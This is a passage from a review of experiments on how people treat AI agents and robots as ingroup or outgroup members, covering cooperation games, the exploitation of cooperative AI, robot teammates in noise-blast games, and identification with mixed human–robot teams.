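Participants may have paid little attention to the AI label. The instructions differed only in whether they mentioned a human or an "AI agent", and participants had little reason to think about the difference, since they could not keep any points and the recipient could not return them. The researchers also deliberately left it vague what an AI would do with money. A smaller weakness is that they alternated the human and AI conditions by day, so the two groups of participants might have differed in other ways.

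The researchers did not sort anyone into groups, so they did not test Prediction 1, that people will favour an AI that shares their group label. Each participant dealt with only one recipient, so no one had to divide points between a human and an AI. Pull scores measure how much more a recipient gets for agreeing, so they can't show whether people are as generous overall to an AI as to a person.

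### Humans and computers as rival categories

de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, did compare generosity to the two directly. They argued that people class other humans as the ingroup and computers as an outgroup by default, because they think computers have less capacity to plan and feel. In four experiments, participants played for lottery tickets with partners who were supposedly either people or computer programs. In fact all the partners were programs.

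The first experiment used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give and the other has no say. Forty-seven people each had 20 lottery tickets to divide with a human and 20 to divide with a computer. On average, they gave the human 33 per cent and the computer 15 per cent. But the researchers had told them that nobody would get the prize if a computer won, so any ticket given to a computer was wasted. It is perhaps more surprising that people gave computers any tickets than that they gave humans more.

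In the second experiment, 184 people at a business school each played with one partner, human or computer, whose virtual face either matched their ethnicity or did not. Partners of the same ethnicity got 23 per cent and others got 13 per cent. Humans got 21 per cent and computers got 15 per cent. The two effects were independent, so a matching face helped a computer about as much as it helped a person. This is fairly good evidence that people can treat a machine as a member of their group while still giving machines less than humans. Ethnicity is hardly a minimal group, though, and a newly invented label might not have the same effect.

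The third experiment created teams through shared payoffs. Each of the 116 participants belonged to a trio that faced another trio, and each had 30 tickets to keep or invest. Tickets invested in the trio's account were multiplied by 2.5 and shared among its three members, while those invested in a common account were multiplied by four and shared among all six players. Each ticket returned 1 to its owner if kept, 0.83 if invested in the trio's account and 0.67 if invested in the common one. Because the trio's account always returned more to the investor than the common one, preferring it does not necessarily show favouritism, and it is more useful to compare trios of different kinds.

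Participants put 13 percentage points more of their tickets into the trio's account than into the common one when all the other players were human, and 14 points more when all the others were computers. With computer teammates and human outsiders, the gap was 0.65 points, and de Melo and colleagues concluded that loyalty to the team and loyalty to humans had cancelled each other out. On that reasoning, the gap should have been largest with human teammates and computer outsiders, but it was only 8 points. The estimates are imprecise enough that this could be due to chance, but the result makes their explanation less convincing.

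A last experiment, with 47 people, gave computer teammates the participant's own ethnicity. Participants favoured these teammates over human outsiders of a different ethnicity, but not over human outsiders of their own. This gives some support to prediction 5, that people will favour an AI on their side over a person on the other side, but the supporting result comes from 24 people.

de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, used a much larger sample of 945 people in the United States and Japan. Participants played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as a person or a machine. The partner had a face typical of one country or the other, and its expressions were neutral, cooperative (joy after both players cooperated) or competitive (joy after exploiting the participant). Behind every face was the same program,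 which defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move.

Participants cooperated with humans in 41 per cent of rounds and with machines in 34 per cent when their partner's face suggested the other country. When the face suggested their own country, they cooperated about equally with both. The gap narrowed partly because, when partners showed no emotion, participants tended to cooperate less with humans of their own culture than with humans of another.

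Partners' emotional expressions mattered more than their country or whether they were machines. Participants cooperated with partners from the other country in 45 per cent of rounds when the partners' expressions were cooperative and 29 per cent when they were competitive. With cooperative expressions, the disadvantage for machines was no longer detectable. This fits the theory that people mainly track alliances, since a smile after mutual cooperation is better evidence of whose side a partner is on than its facial features are.

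When an AI is given a human category such as gender, people can also apply their prejudices about that category to it. Bazazi and colleagues (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, studied how people treat AI partners with gender labels. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025), the 402 participants exploited female-labelled AI and distrusted male-labelled AI much as they did human partners with those labels, though they exploited female-labelled AI even more than female-labelled humans.

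### Exploiting a cooperative AI

People might cooperate less with an AI because they expect it not to cooperate, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments designed to separate these motives. American participants played a game once, either with a person or with an AI that made each choice as often as people had. The participants also predicted what their partner would do.

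In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with a small payoff for both or trust the second player. The second player can then share a larger sum equally, or take nearly one and a half times as much and leave the first with nothing. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst result for both players. In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than if both had cooperated. The team also invented a Reciprocity game, in which the participant moves last, after the partner has taken a risk that could not benefit the partner.

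The table gives the participant's earnings when the partner cooperates, and the share of participants who cooperated.

| Game and move | Earned by cooperating | Earned by defecting | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | $1.40 | $0.60 | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | $1.40 | $2.00 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | $1.40 | $2.00 | 49% | 36% |
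| Chicken | $1.40 | $2.00 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | $2.00 | $1.00 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | $1.00 | $2.00 | 43% | 22% |

People cooperated clearly less with the AI than with humans only when they could profit from betraying it. They did not expect the AI to behave worse than a human. In the Trust game, 83 per cent of second players thought the AI would cooperate, and 79 per cent thought a human would. The Trust result is by far the strongest. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the researchers tested only for a drop in cooperation, and a test for a difference in either direction would have left both results just short of the usual significance threshold.

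Karpus and colleagues argue that this isn't how people treat an outgroup. In human experiments with the same games, people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, but participants here expected as much cooperation from the AI as from humans. That rules out mistrust, but under social identity theory people may also cooperate less because they care less about what outsiders get. The Stag Hunt result is better evidence for Karpus and colleagues' view. Most participants gave up a chance to beat the AI in order to earn more themselves, whereas some of Tajfel's boys gave up money for their own group to stay ahead of the other group.

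The effect varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans who had already played those games. In the Trust game, 66 per cent of Japanese second players cooperated with a human and 56 per cent with an AI, compared with 75 and 34 per cent of Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese players cooperated at nearly the same rate with humans (41 per cent) and AI (42 per cent).

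The study cannot rule out that Japanese people exploit AI, because the researchers calculated that they had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a drop of the size they observed. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger, but only in the Trust game. De Melo and Terada found no such difference between the same two countries, although their participants played many rounds with a partner who had a face.

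### Games with groups and with a language model

The AI could not respond to betrayal in these one-off games, but more recent experiments have used longer ones. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, grouped three people with a simple program labelled as either a human or an AI. For ten rounds, each player had 100 tokens and could put any number into a common pot, which grew by half and was then divided equally. For each token contributed, the player lost a net 0.625 tokens and every other member gained 0.375.

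The researchers had expected the AI label to reduce contributions. It made no detectable difference among the 236 participants they analysed, and a further test indicated that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens. Contributions depended mainly on what the participant and the rest of the group had given in the previous round. Mutzner and colleagues point out that players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had done. Another, simpler reason is that anyone who held back tokens to deprive the AI also deprived two other people.

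In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played seven prisoner's dilemma games in pairs in a laboratory. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average. Most participants played against GPT-5.2, a language model made by OpenAI. Some of them could not communicate with it, some could chat before each game, and others could chat before every round. A fourth group played against another person and chatted with them before every round.

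Without chat, participants cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds. One conversation before each game raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. With chat before every round, participants cooperated with the AI about 8 percentage points more often than with a human. That gap was borderline statistically significant and no longer detectable in the last three games.

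People also seemed to play differently against the AI. Against a human, the most common strategy was to copy the other player's last move, which best described 40 per cent of participants. Against the AI, that strategy was absent, and the most common was to cooperate whatever the other player did, also at 40 per cent. This difference is less certain than the cooperation rates, because people who rarely see a defection look like unconditional cooperators even if they would have retaliated.

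GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, but it punished defection for longer than humans did, so exploiting it could lose a player more than it gained. This may explain why the result appears to contradict the finding that people exploit a cooperative AI. It is also consistent with people cooperating with a machine that can return or withhold a favour, as bounded generalised reciprocity would predict, although the experiment didn't vary that ability. No pairs of humans played without chat, so it is unclear whether conversation removed a disadvantage for the AI or whether none existed. The AI also cooperated more than human partners did, so the effect of its behaviour is confounded with the effect of knowing that it was an AI. Anwar and Georgalos cite several experiments from 2025 in which people cooperated less when they knew that they faced an AI.

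### Why the results differ, and what follows for cooperation

The results of the allocation experiment and the games conflict less than they appear to, because only the games compared people's generosity towards machines with their generosity towards humans. When de Melo and colleagues measured both ethnic bias and bias against computers, participants gave more to computers and humans whose faces matched their own ethnicity, but they still gave computers less than humans.

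The stakes also differ. In the Trust game, generosity costs the second player 60 cents, and most Americans kept the money when their partner was a machine. Generosity cost participants nothing in Zhuang and colleagues' design, so a bias that appears only when being generous is expensive would not show up there.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies and found that they differed drastically in what happened to a machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. The researchers then compared these arrangements in an experiment with 1,198 people. In a dictator game, people gave a machine almost twice as much when they knew that a person would receive its earnings as when they had no information, according to *Sample Project*, a summary of the research by the Max Planck Institute for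 Human Development. Without that information, people made whatever assumption suited them about where the money went.

This suggests that some of the apparent bias against machines is reluctance to waste money, but that does not explain all of it. When Karpus and colleagues told some American participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, those participants still exploited it in the Trust game, though an institution may arouse less sympathy than a person.

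Guilt could account for some of the rest. *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had already linked guilt to how people treat machines. When Karpus and colleagues asked participants to rate their guilt from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner averaged 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a human. Japanese participants were also less inclined than Americans to exploit AI in the Trust game. But the study asked about feelings only after the game, so it cannot show that expecting to feel guilty restrained people.

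If people exploit AI because they think nobody gets hurt, then calling the AI a teammate may increase cooperation less than showing them who would be harmed. A driver might hesitate to cut off a delivery robot if it were obvious that a particular person was waiting for the parcel. In games like Stag Hunt, where both sides gain from cooperating, there may be little need for either approach.

Rewards and punishments can also counteract people's bias against partners they assume to be machines, according to Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. This is awkward for developers who want an AI to be accommodating however its users behave. Karpus and colleagues (2021) warned that people may find it easier to take advantage of AI if companies and lawmakers advertise it as benevolent by default.

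## Experiments that put people and robots on the same team

In most of those games, the AI was a stranger whom people could reward or exploit. Other researchers have made a machine the participant's teammate by giving the two a shared name, result or opponent. These experiments began with desktop computers in the 1990s and continued with small robots, and almost all are older than today's language models.

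### A common name or a common result

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, separated the first two of these. They asked 56 undergraduates to imagine being stranded in a desert and to rank twelve items, such as a flashlight, a compass and a quart of water, by how much each would help them survive. Each student discussed the items one by one with a computer that had its own ranking, then made a final ranking.

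The computer's seemingly independent ranking came from applying a fixed rule to the student's own list. For example, the item the student ranked second always went into fifth place. This meant that every student faced the same amount of disagreement. The computer's comments on the items were also the same for everyone.

The researchers told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer", and told the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Within each half, they told some students that they would get the same evaluation as the computer, and told the rest that only their own work would count.

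The shared evaluation affected all seven measures. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team with the computer, thought it more similar to themselves, and moved their final rankings closer to its list. The team name had no detectable effect on any of the measures. The F statistic, which averages about 1 when a manipulation has no effect, was 12.5 for the shared evaluation's effect on team feeling and 10.8 for its effect on the rankings, but below 1 on every measure for the team name.

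This counts against prediction 1, that people will favour an AI that shares their group label. But none of the students worked with a human partner, so the name might have failed between people too. Nass and colleagues suspected this, and suggested that a label works between people only when it makes them feel that they depend on one another, which is close to Yamagishi's view of Tajfel's experiments. Tajfel's boys could reward one another, which nobody in the desert task could do.

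Nass and colleagues also noted that people depend on their computers in almost every task, so a designer could create a team feeling by drawing attention to that dependence. This has both benefits and risks for oversight. The students gave more weight to the computer's suggestions when they received the same evaluation as the computer, although the suggestions were no better.

### Robots with a nationality or a colour

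Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt gave a robot a nationality in *Social categorization of social robots* (2012). According to Jarrett's *Robot prejudice* (2012), 78 German students looked at identical pictures of a robot. Half read that it was called Armin, a typical German name, and came from Germany. The others read that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university. The students who saw "Armin" rated the robot as warmer and better designed and thought it had more of a mind. They also felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it.

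Nationality is not a minimal group, though, because people already hold beliefs about it. *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception* points out that a robot's country of origin brings stereotypes, including beliefs about competence. The higher rating for Armin's design may therefore partly reflect the reputation of German engineering. A sample of Turkish students would have helped to test this explanation, because ingroup favouritism predicts that they would prefer Arman. Jarrett regretted that the researchers had not measured the participants' prejudice against Turkish people, which would have shown whether unprejudiced participants also preferred Armin.

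In *Minimal group*, Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2011) removed the national stereotypes and assigned 45 people either to the same group as NAO, a small humanoid robot that many laboratories use, or to a different group. The groups differed only in colour, according to *The black sheep effect* (Steain, Stanton and Stevens, 2019). People in NAO's group rated it more favourably and saw it as more humanlike. They were also more willing to deal with robots in general, which is surprising because goodwill towards one member of an outgroup often fails to spread to the rest. The team published a journal version, *When a robot's group membership matters*, in 2013.

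The sample was very small for this kind of effect. If group membership affects ratings of robots about as much as it affects cooperation between people (d = 0.32), an experiment with 45 participants in two groups has less than a one in five chance of detecting it. Small experiments that do find an effect tend to overestimate it.

*The impact of intergroup bias on trust and approach behaviour* describes two further experiments, in which people joined a "robot" or "computer" group and then played a visual tracking game with a NAO robot. Steain and colleagues report that people assigned to the outgroup sat further from the robot. These labels were less arbitrary than a colour because they were based on how well a person was supposedly suited to working with robots.

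Labels therefore seem to have worked for robots but not for the blue computer. One possible reason is that a robot has a face and a body, the kind of cues that Lombard and Xu expect to be enough for a social response. Another is that participants had to give up their own judgement to change a survival ranking, but not to rate a robot kindly. Half of Nass's students had also just heard that they would be judged individually. Nobody appears to have varied these conditions within one experiment.

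### Teams with an opponent

*Teammates First* (Marlena Fraune, Selma Šabanović and Eliot Smith, 2017) describes an experiment with two rival teams, each with two people and two robots. The robots were less than a foot tall and shaped like an upturned cup, with a head and two eyes. Players could assign blasts of noise to one another, and the researchers used the loudness of the blasts to measure how well players treated each other.

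Participants gave softer noise blasts to their own team than to the other, and softer blasts to humans than to robots. Team mattered more, so they gave softer blasts to robots on their own team than to humans on the other. *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) also reports that blasts for teammates were about 0.8 times as loud as those for opponents, even before participants had heard any noise themselves. They gave their human teammate no louder blasts than they gave themselves.

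Fraune's 2020 experiment tested whether the result depends on what the robots are like. The 81 participants were students at New Mexico State University, with an average age of 19. They arrived in groups of four and introduced themselves by name. A random draw then split each group into two pairs, one wearing red armbands and the other blue. Each pair then met its two robot teammates, which also wore armbands.

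Forty-five of the students met NAO robots, which sat on a table and greeted them in English. The other 36 met two iRobot Creates, wheeled discs with the same body as a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which stayed on the floor and beeped. Fraune told all the students that the robots heard much as humans do and that noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as it was for people.

The students then sat in separate rooms and guessed the prices of things like couches and watches. They believed that the computer averaged each team's guesses, that the closer team won the round, and that one randomly chosen winner then set the noise for all eight players. In fact, each student played alone against a program that made the student's team win half the rounds and gave the student control of the noise four times.

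The blasts ranged from 80 to 135 decibels in steps of five, and a participant could use each level only once per round. This ruled out treating everyone equally, but it didn't force anyone to be cruel. There were twelve levels for eight players, so a participant could keep everyone at or below 115 decibels. The chart on the screen put the threshold of pain at 120. (No participant really heard more than 100.)

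Again, students gave softer blasts to teammates than to opponents, and softer blasts to humans than to robots. The effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.59 for team membership and 0.18 for whether the player was a human or a robot. Robot teammates, both beeping discs and NAOs, got softer blasts than human opponents.

Fraune asks what else people might do if they will give painful noise to humans to spare a robot, but her data suggest that the students doubted the noise hurt anyone. When she asked whether each player had felt pain, the average answers were between 3.2 and 3.8 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), for humans and robots alike. The students' choices therefore show whom they favoured, but are poor evidence that they would injure a person for a robot's sake.

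A follow-up with 102 participants in the United States varied the number of robots in each team of four from one to three, and the results stayed the same. Collins, Fraune and colleagues (2024), in *Ties That Bind*, ran a similar game with Japanese students, who also favoured the humans and robots on their own team. The Japanese students saw the robots as more humanlike than Americans did and treated them better. Similarly, Japanese players in the Trust game exploited AI less than Americans did.

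### Humanlike and machinelike robots

Contrary to Fraune's expectation, students did not treat the humanlike robots better overall than the machinelike ones on any of her twelve measures. They did treat the humanlike NAOs more like humans than they treated the machinelike discs, both in the noise they assigned and in how positively they felt. On the seven-point scale, their positive feelings averaged 3.1 towards machinelike teammates and 3.8 towards human opponents. With humanlike robots, the two averages were nearly equal, at 3.8 for teammates and 3.7 for opponents.

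This evidence is much weaker than the evidence about teams. Fraune tested eight hypotheses on twelve measures, which makes 96 tests, and about five of those would pass the usual threshold by chance alone. The result for noise only just passed it (p = 0.039). The two kinds of robot also differed in speech, shape, movement and position in the room, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

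Prediction 3 is that social cues trigger the norm of favouring insiders. The machinelike robots had hardly any such cues, and people still spared them, so a robot does not need a face or a voice to be favoured once it is on a team with a common result. The results also don't support Prediction 4, that people will treat an AI more as an outsider the more capable and humanlike it is. But the NAOs did not outperform anyone, whereas the threatening android in Yogeeswaran and colleagues' study supposedly could.

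### Which counts for more, the team or being human?

Each player in these games belonged to two categories, a team and a kind (human or robot). A robot teammate was an insider by team but an outsider by kind, and a human opponent was the reverse. The table gives Fraune's average ratings on the seven-point scale. The last two columns, calculated from those averages, give the advantage of teammates over opponents and of humans over robots.

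| Rating | Human teammate | Robot teammate | Human opponent | Robot opponent | Team advantage | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling like one group | 5.41 | 4.49 | 3.73 | 3.59 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| Liking | 6.20 | 5.64 | 5.57 | 5.32 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Positive emotions | 4.04 | 3.49 | 3.74 | 3.38 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Ability to feel | 5.66 | 3.67 | 5.46 | 3.92 | −0.03 | 1.77 |

A robot teammate ranks above a human opponent exactly when the advantage of being a teammate is larger than the advantage of being human. For the feeling of being one group, the team advantage was 1.29 and the human advantage was 0.53, so robot teammates scored 0.76 higher than human opponents (4.49 versus 3.73).

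Which category wins thus depends on what people are judging. The team dominates when the question is who is on our side. For liking, the two advantages are about equal, and students did not like their robot teammates detectably more than their human opponents. The team made no difference to how much ability to feel they saw in a player. (Fraune's text says that they credited robot teammates with more of this ability than human opponents, but her averages show the opposite by a wide margin.)

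Students gave softer blasts of noise to robots on their own team than to people on the other team, even though they rated the robots as much less able to feel. Seeing a richer mind in the robots therefore cannot explain why students favoured them. Students gave softer blasts to teammates when they felt more like one group with them (a correlation of −0.40 for humans and −0.26 for robots) and when they found them more useful (−0.22 and −0.33). None of these ratings predicted the noise that students gave to opponents. Fraune concludes that closeness to the ingroup drove the favouritism more than dislike of the outgroup, much as Yamagishi and Mifune's students gave extra to insiders without giving less to outsiders.

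Students distinguished between humans and robots much more on their own team than on the opposing team. They felt more like one group with their human teammate than with their robot teammates, by 0.92 points, but the gap between human and robot opponents was only 0.14. Fraune offers two explanations. People tend to see outsiders as much the same, which psychologists call the outgroup homogeneity effect, so they may not distinguish the other team's humans from its robots. Or they may regard a robot as an untypical member of their own team, who gets only part of the benefit of belonging. The ratings fit this second explanation quite well, since being on the student's own team raised a human's rating by 1.68 points and a robot's by 0.90.

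### What competition adds to a label

Besides armbands, which are only labels, Fraune's teams had a common score, an opponent who won when they lost, and the prospect of unpleasant noise from the other side. Students could therefore tell who was likely to help or harm them, and Kurzban and colleagues would expect that to matter more than the colour of the armband. The noise results are the best support so far for prediction 5, that people will favour an AI on their side over a person on the other side.

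Expected favours could also explain the result. Students believed that any member of the winning team might set the noise, so a robot they had spared a loud blast might later do the same for them. Nobody could see who had set the noise or what the others had received, so nobody could repay a particular player. But bounded generalised reciprocity requires only the belief that team members look after each other. The program encouraged that belief by making teammates' blasts 15 per cent softer on average than opponents'. In the earlier experiment, however, the bias appeared before anyone had heard a blast.

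A comparison with de Melo and colleagues' trios suggests that rivalry may be important. Those trios had a joint account but were not trying to beat each other, and on average people with computer teammates did not favour them over human outsiders. Fraune's teams were trying to win, and her students did favour the robots. The tasks differ in too many other ways to show that rivalry made the difference, as one involved lottery tickets and the other noise. A better test would keep Fraune's armbands and robots but remove first the opponent and then the common score. If Nass and colleagues are right, the favouritism should remain after the first change and disappear after the second.

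This kind of loyalty can interfere with a team's work. Fraune cites research on military squads that had bonded with their bomb-disposal robots and hesitated to send them into danger, even though that was the robots' purpose.

### When a robot teammate performs badly

The black sheep effect is the tendency to judge a bad member of one's own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider. In one experiment, participants thought worse of someone who had deserted the participants' team for a rival than of someone who had deserted the other team. The usual explanation, from social identity theory, is that a bad member spoils the group's image, so the others disown them.

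Steain and colleagues looked for the effect with two NAO robots and psychology students at Western Sydney University. The students played a shell game on a screen, tracking one of three moving cups. The robots gave their own answers, and the student could keep their first answer or switch. "Psyc Bot" supposedly ran on an algorithm by psychologists at the students' own university, and "Eng Bot" on one by engineers in Cape Town. A hidden experimenter controlled both robots.

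A first experiment, with 18 students, checked whether this story created an ingroup. Students put their chairs closer to Psyc Bot (136 centimetres away on average, against 150 for Eng Bot), and 15 of the 18 chose it for a further task. But they were no more likely to take its advice than Eng Bot's. They switched answers 54 per cent of the time when both robots gave the same answer against theirs, compared with 22 per cent for a single robot. When the robots disagreed with the student and with each other, nobody switched. Following a joint answer made sense because the students thought the robots used independent algorithms, but it would make less sense with two AI advisers that ran on the same model and shared its mistakes.

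In the second experiment, with 72 students, one robot in each session was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. The researchers also varied the robots' posture and gaze to make them seem warm or cold, but this had no detectable effect. They report that students rated an inaccurate Psyc Bot as less intelligent, trustworthy and warm than an inaccurate Eng Bot, as the black sheep effect predicts.

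The other measures do not fit so well. When Psyc Bot was the inaccurate robot, students sat further from it (151 centimetres) than from Eng Bot (134), which Steain and colleagues count as a black sheep effect. But Eng Bot was then the accurate robot, so students may just have preferred the better partner. If the groups were of equal size, the reported averages imply that students also sat slightly further from Psyc Bot when it was the accurate one (about 147 centimetres, against 144 for Eng Bot). That looks like a general preference for Eng Bot, the reverse of what the first experiment found. Accuracy had no detectable effect on which robot students chose to deal with.

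The result was the opposite for taking advice. Students followed an inaccurate Eng Bot less often than an accurate one, but accuracy made no significant difference to how often they followed Psyc Bot. If this holds up, it is the more worrying finding for oversight, because people would rate a poor AI teammate lower in a questionnaire but keep taking its advice.

The students may not have noticed poor performance. They never learned which answers were right, so to them an inaccurate robot was just one that disagreed with them more often. Steain and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that dissent can threaten a group's identity too. Disliking a robot for disagreeing is a different problem from disliking it for being wrong, because a useful colleague sometimes has to point out the others' mistakes.

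The effect is also somewhat uncertain in humans. *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. Participants read about offenders, such as basketball fans who had started a fight, and judged those from their own group no more harshly than outsiders (d = −0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.06). Bonetto and colleagues point out that many earlier studies had very small samples. Their own experiments used written descriptions, so the effect could still occur among people who actually work together, but a single robot experiment with mixed results is only weak evidence.

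### Repeats with newer machines

The noise experiments have the best replication record, with the same basic result in the United States and Japan. However, members of one network of researchers ran all of them, and the robots did little beyond greeting people or beeping. Steain's robots had a hidden human operator. No published study appears to have repeated any of the experiments in this section with a present-day language model as the teammate.

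Some newer studies partly overlap with these experiments. De Melo and Terada's results with national faces give some support to Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's finding. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zu asymmetrischen Teamdynamiken in der Mensch-Roboter Kollaboration erschienen* (2026) summarises a preregistered study of 117 people in a manufacturing task with a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot. Being left out by the co-worker threatened participants' sense of belonging and self-esteem.

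The older experiments could understate or overstate how strongly people respond to current AI. Fraune's robots could not discuss a price with their teammates, and conversation may matter a great deal, as it did in Anwar and Georgalos's games with GPT-5.2. But Heyselaar failed to replicate the politeness experiment, which suggests that some social responses to a machine fade as people get used to it.

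A language model can also advise both teams at once, whereas a robot has one body and can wear only one team's armband. People who know this may find it hard to see their team's copy of the model as an ally and the other team's copy as an opponent. An experimenter could test this by running Fraune's game with language models as teammates, telling some participants that both teams have the same model and others that the teams have different models.

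## Experiments and surveys on shared identity and contact with AI

The students in Fraune's study sided with their robots in a game against another team. Most people who work with AI have no such opponent, so it matters whether a shared identity or ordinary contact can change who or what they count as part of their group. A shared identity could work for or against AI, because the wider group might include both people and AI or only people.

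### Robots as the outsiders who unite people

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested whether robots can unite people. They reasoned that differences of race or religion seem small compared with the difference between a person and a robot, so thinking about robot workers should make people see all humans as one group. The theory of competition that Sherif supported predicts instead that if robots make jobs scarcer, people should become more hostile to immigrants and other rivals for the remaining jobs.

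The team ran six studies with 3,312 people. In the first, 181 people rated how anxious various groups made them. Those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation (a correlation of −0.18). However, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer before running their regressions, to adjust for people who give high ratings to everything. This pushes the results towards a negative relationship, because if someone's score for robots is above their own average, their other scores must on balance be below it.

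The experiments are better evidence. In one, 323 people read a news article that presented robots either as taking over human jobs or as a passing fad. Those who read that robots were taking over jobs reported less anxiety about outgroups and rejected fewer outgroups as neighbours. Both differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.044 and 0.048), and no group read a neutral article for comparison.

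A further 599 people rated how they would feel about members of four human outgroups in roles such as their manager or their child's spouse. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" in the same roles, and this half rated the human outgroups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. The effect is clear, but it may reflect how people use a scale, since someone who rates a robot lowest may rate every human higher without feeling any closer to them.

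That explanation fits the next experiment less well. In it, 729 people each acted as treasurer of an imaginary future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 workers. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less on average than White workers. When about a quarter of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The smaller gap between White and Asian workers also shrank, but that change could easily be due to chance. The bonuses were hypothetical, and even the $4.67 gap was under 5 per cent of an equal share of $100.

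In one experiment by Jackson and colleagues, people wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, breakfast, or a stressful situation. Those who wrote about robots identified with about one more human group from a list of twelve than the others did, but they were no less prejudiced. The researchers suspected that their new measure of identity was so absorbing that it had masked the effect on prejudice. When they used a simpler measure with another 607 people, those who had read about robots rated outgroups about 5 points higher out of 100. Across all six studies, they put the average effect at d = 0.26, which is small.

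The same researchers found the opposite outside the laboratory. Across 37 countries, prejudice had grown more in those that had automated fastest over the previous 42 years, and rising unemployment explained part of the link. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* also describes automation as straining relations between native-born workers and immigrants. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people see humanoid robots as a rival group but see self-checkout tills only as economic change. People who don't realise they lost their job to automation may also blame foreigners. People could see a chatbot either way, since it talks like a person but is introduced as office software.

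These studies measured attitudes to people, so they don't show that participants turned against robots. But if people unite because they see robots as outsiders, their shared identity excludes robots. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments in which people denied robots humanlike capacities in order to favour their own species. That attitude could make cooperation harder, although people who see AI as an outsider may also check its work more carefully.

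### Belonging to a team that includes robots

Savela, Kaakinen and colleagues (2020), in *Sharing a work team with robots*, studied teams that include both people and robots. They asked two samples of Americans, 1,003 and 969 people, to imagine starting a new job in a five-member team whose other four members were all people, all robots or a mixture. Participants then rated their agreement with 14 statements about the team on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements measured their bond with the team ("I am glad to be a member of this team"), and others measured how similar its members seemed to each other and to the participant.

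| Imagined teammates | Sample | Overall identification | Bond | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 1 | 4.88 | 4.92 | 4.76 |
| Three people, one robot | 1 | 4.67 | 4.72 | 4.53 |
| Four robots | 1 | 3.85 | 4.07 | 3.30 |
| Four people | 2 | 4.58 | 4.57 | 4.62 |
| One person, three robots | 2 | 3.99 | 4.17 | 3.52 |
| Four robots | 2 | 3.83 | 3.97 | 3.47 |

People identified less with teams that included robots, but even the all-robot team scored close to the midpoint of the scale, so people were lukewarm about it rather than rejecting it. Including robots also reduced people's sense of similarity to their teammates more than their bond with the team. People can apparently feel some attachment to a team whose members they don't resemble, which is encouraging for efforts to build a common identity with machines.

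Savela and colleagues argue that people feel threatened when humans become a minority in the team. The similarity scores fit this quite well, since three robots lowered them almost as much as four did. The overall scores fit about equally well with a simpler account in which each robot lowers identification by roughly the same amount. Identification fell by 0.21 points with one robot, by 0.59 with three, and by 0.75 or 1.03 with four, or about 0.2 to 0.26 per robot. The researchers did not measure threat, and a companion study, *Emotional reactions to robot colleagues in a role-playing experiment* (2021), attributes people's lack of enthusiasm to the oddness of the situation and the lack of social interaction. People who imagine working with four industrial arms might therefore identify less with the team because they expect to be lonely.

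How employers evaluate people may matter more than who is on the team. Geoffrey Leonardelli, a professor at the Rotman School of Management, says that comparing badly with other people can make workers feel replaceable and so afraid that robots will take their place. In research by Leonardelli and colleagues, participants were told that their evaluation and rewards would depend on a human–robot team rather than on their individual work. They remained nervous, but their attitudes to work did not suffer. This agrees with the desert task of Nass and colleagues, in which a shared evaluation made participants feel like part of a team but a shared name did not. The nervousness may have remained because a team bonus doesn't stop an employer from replacing the human members later.

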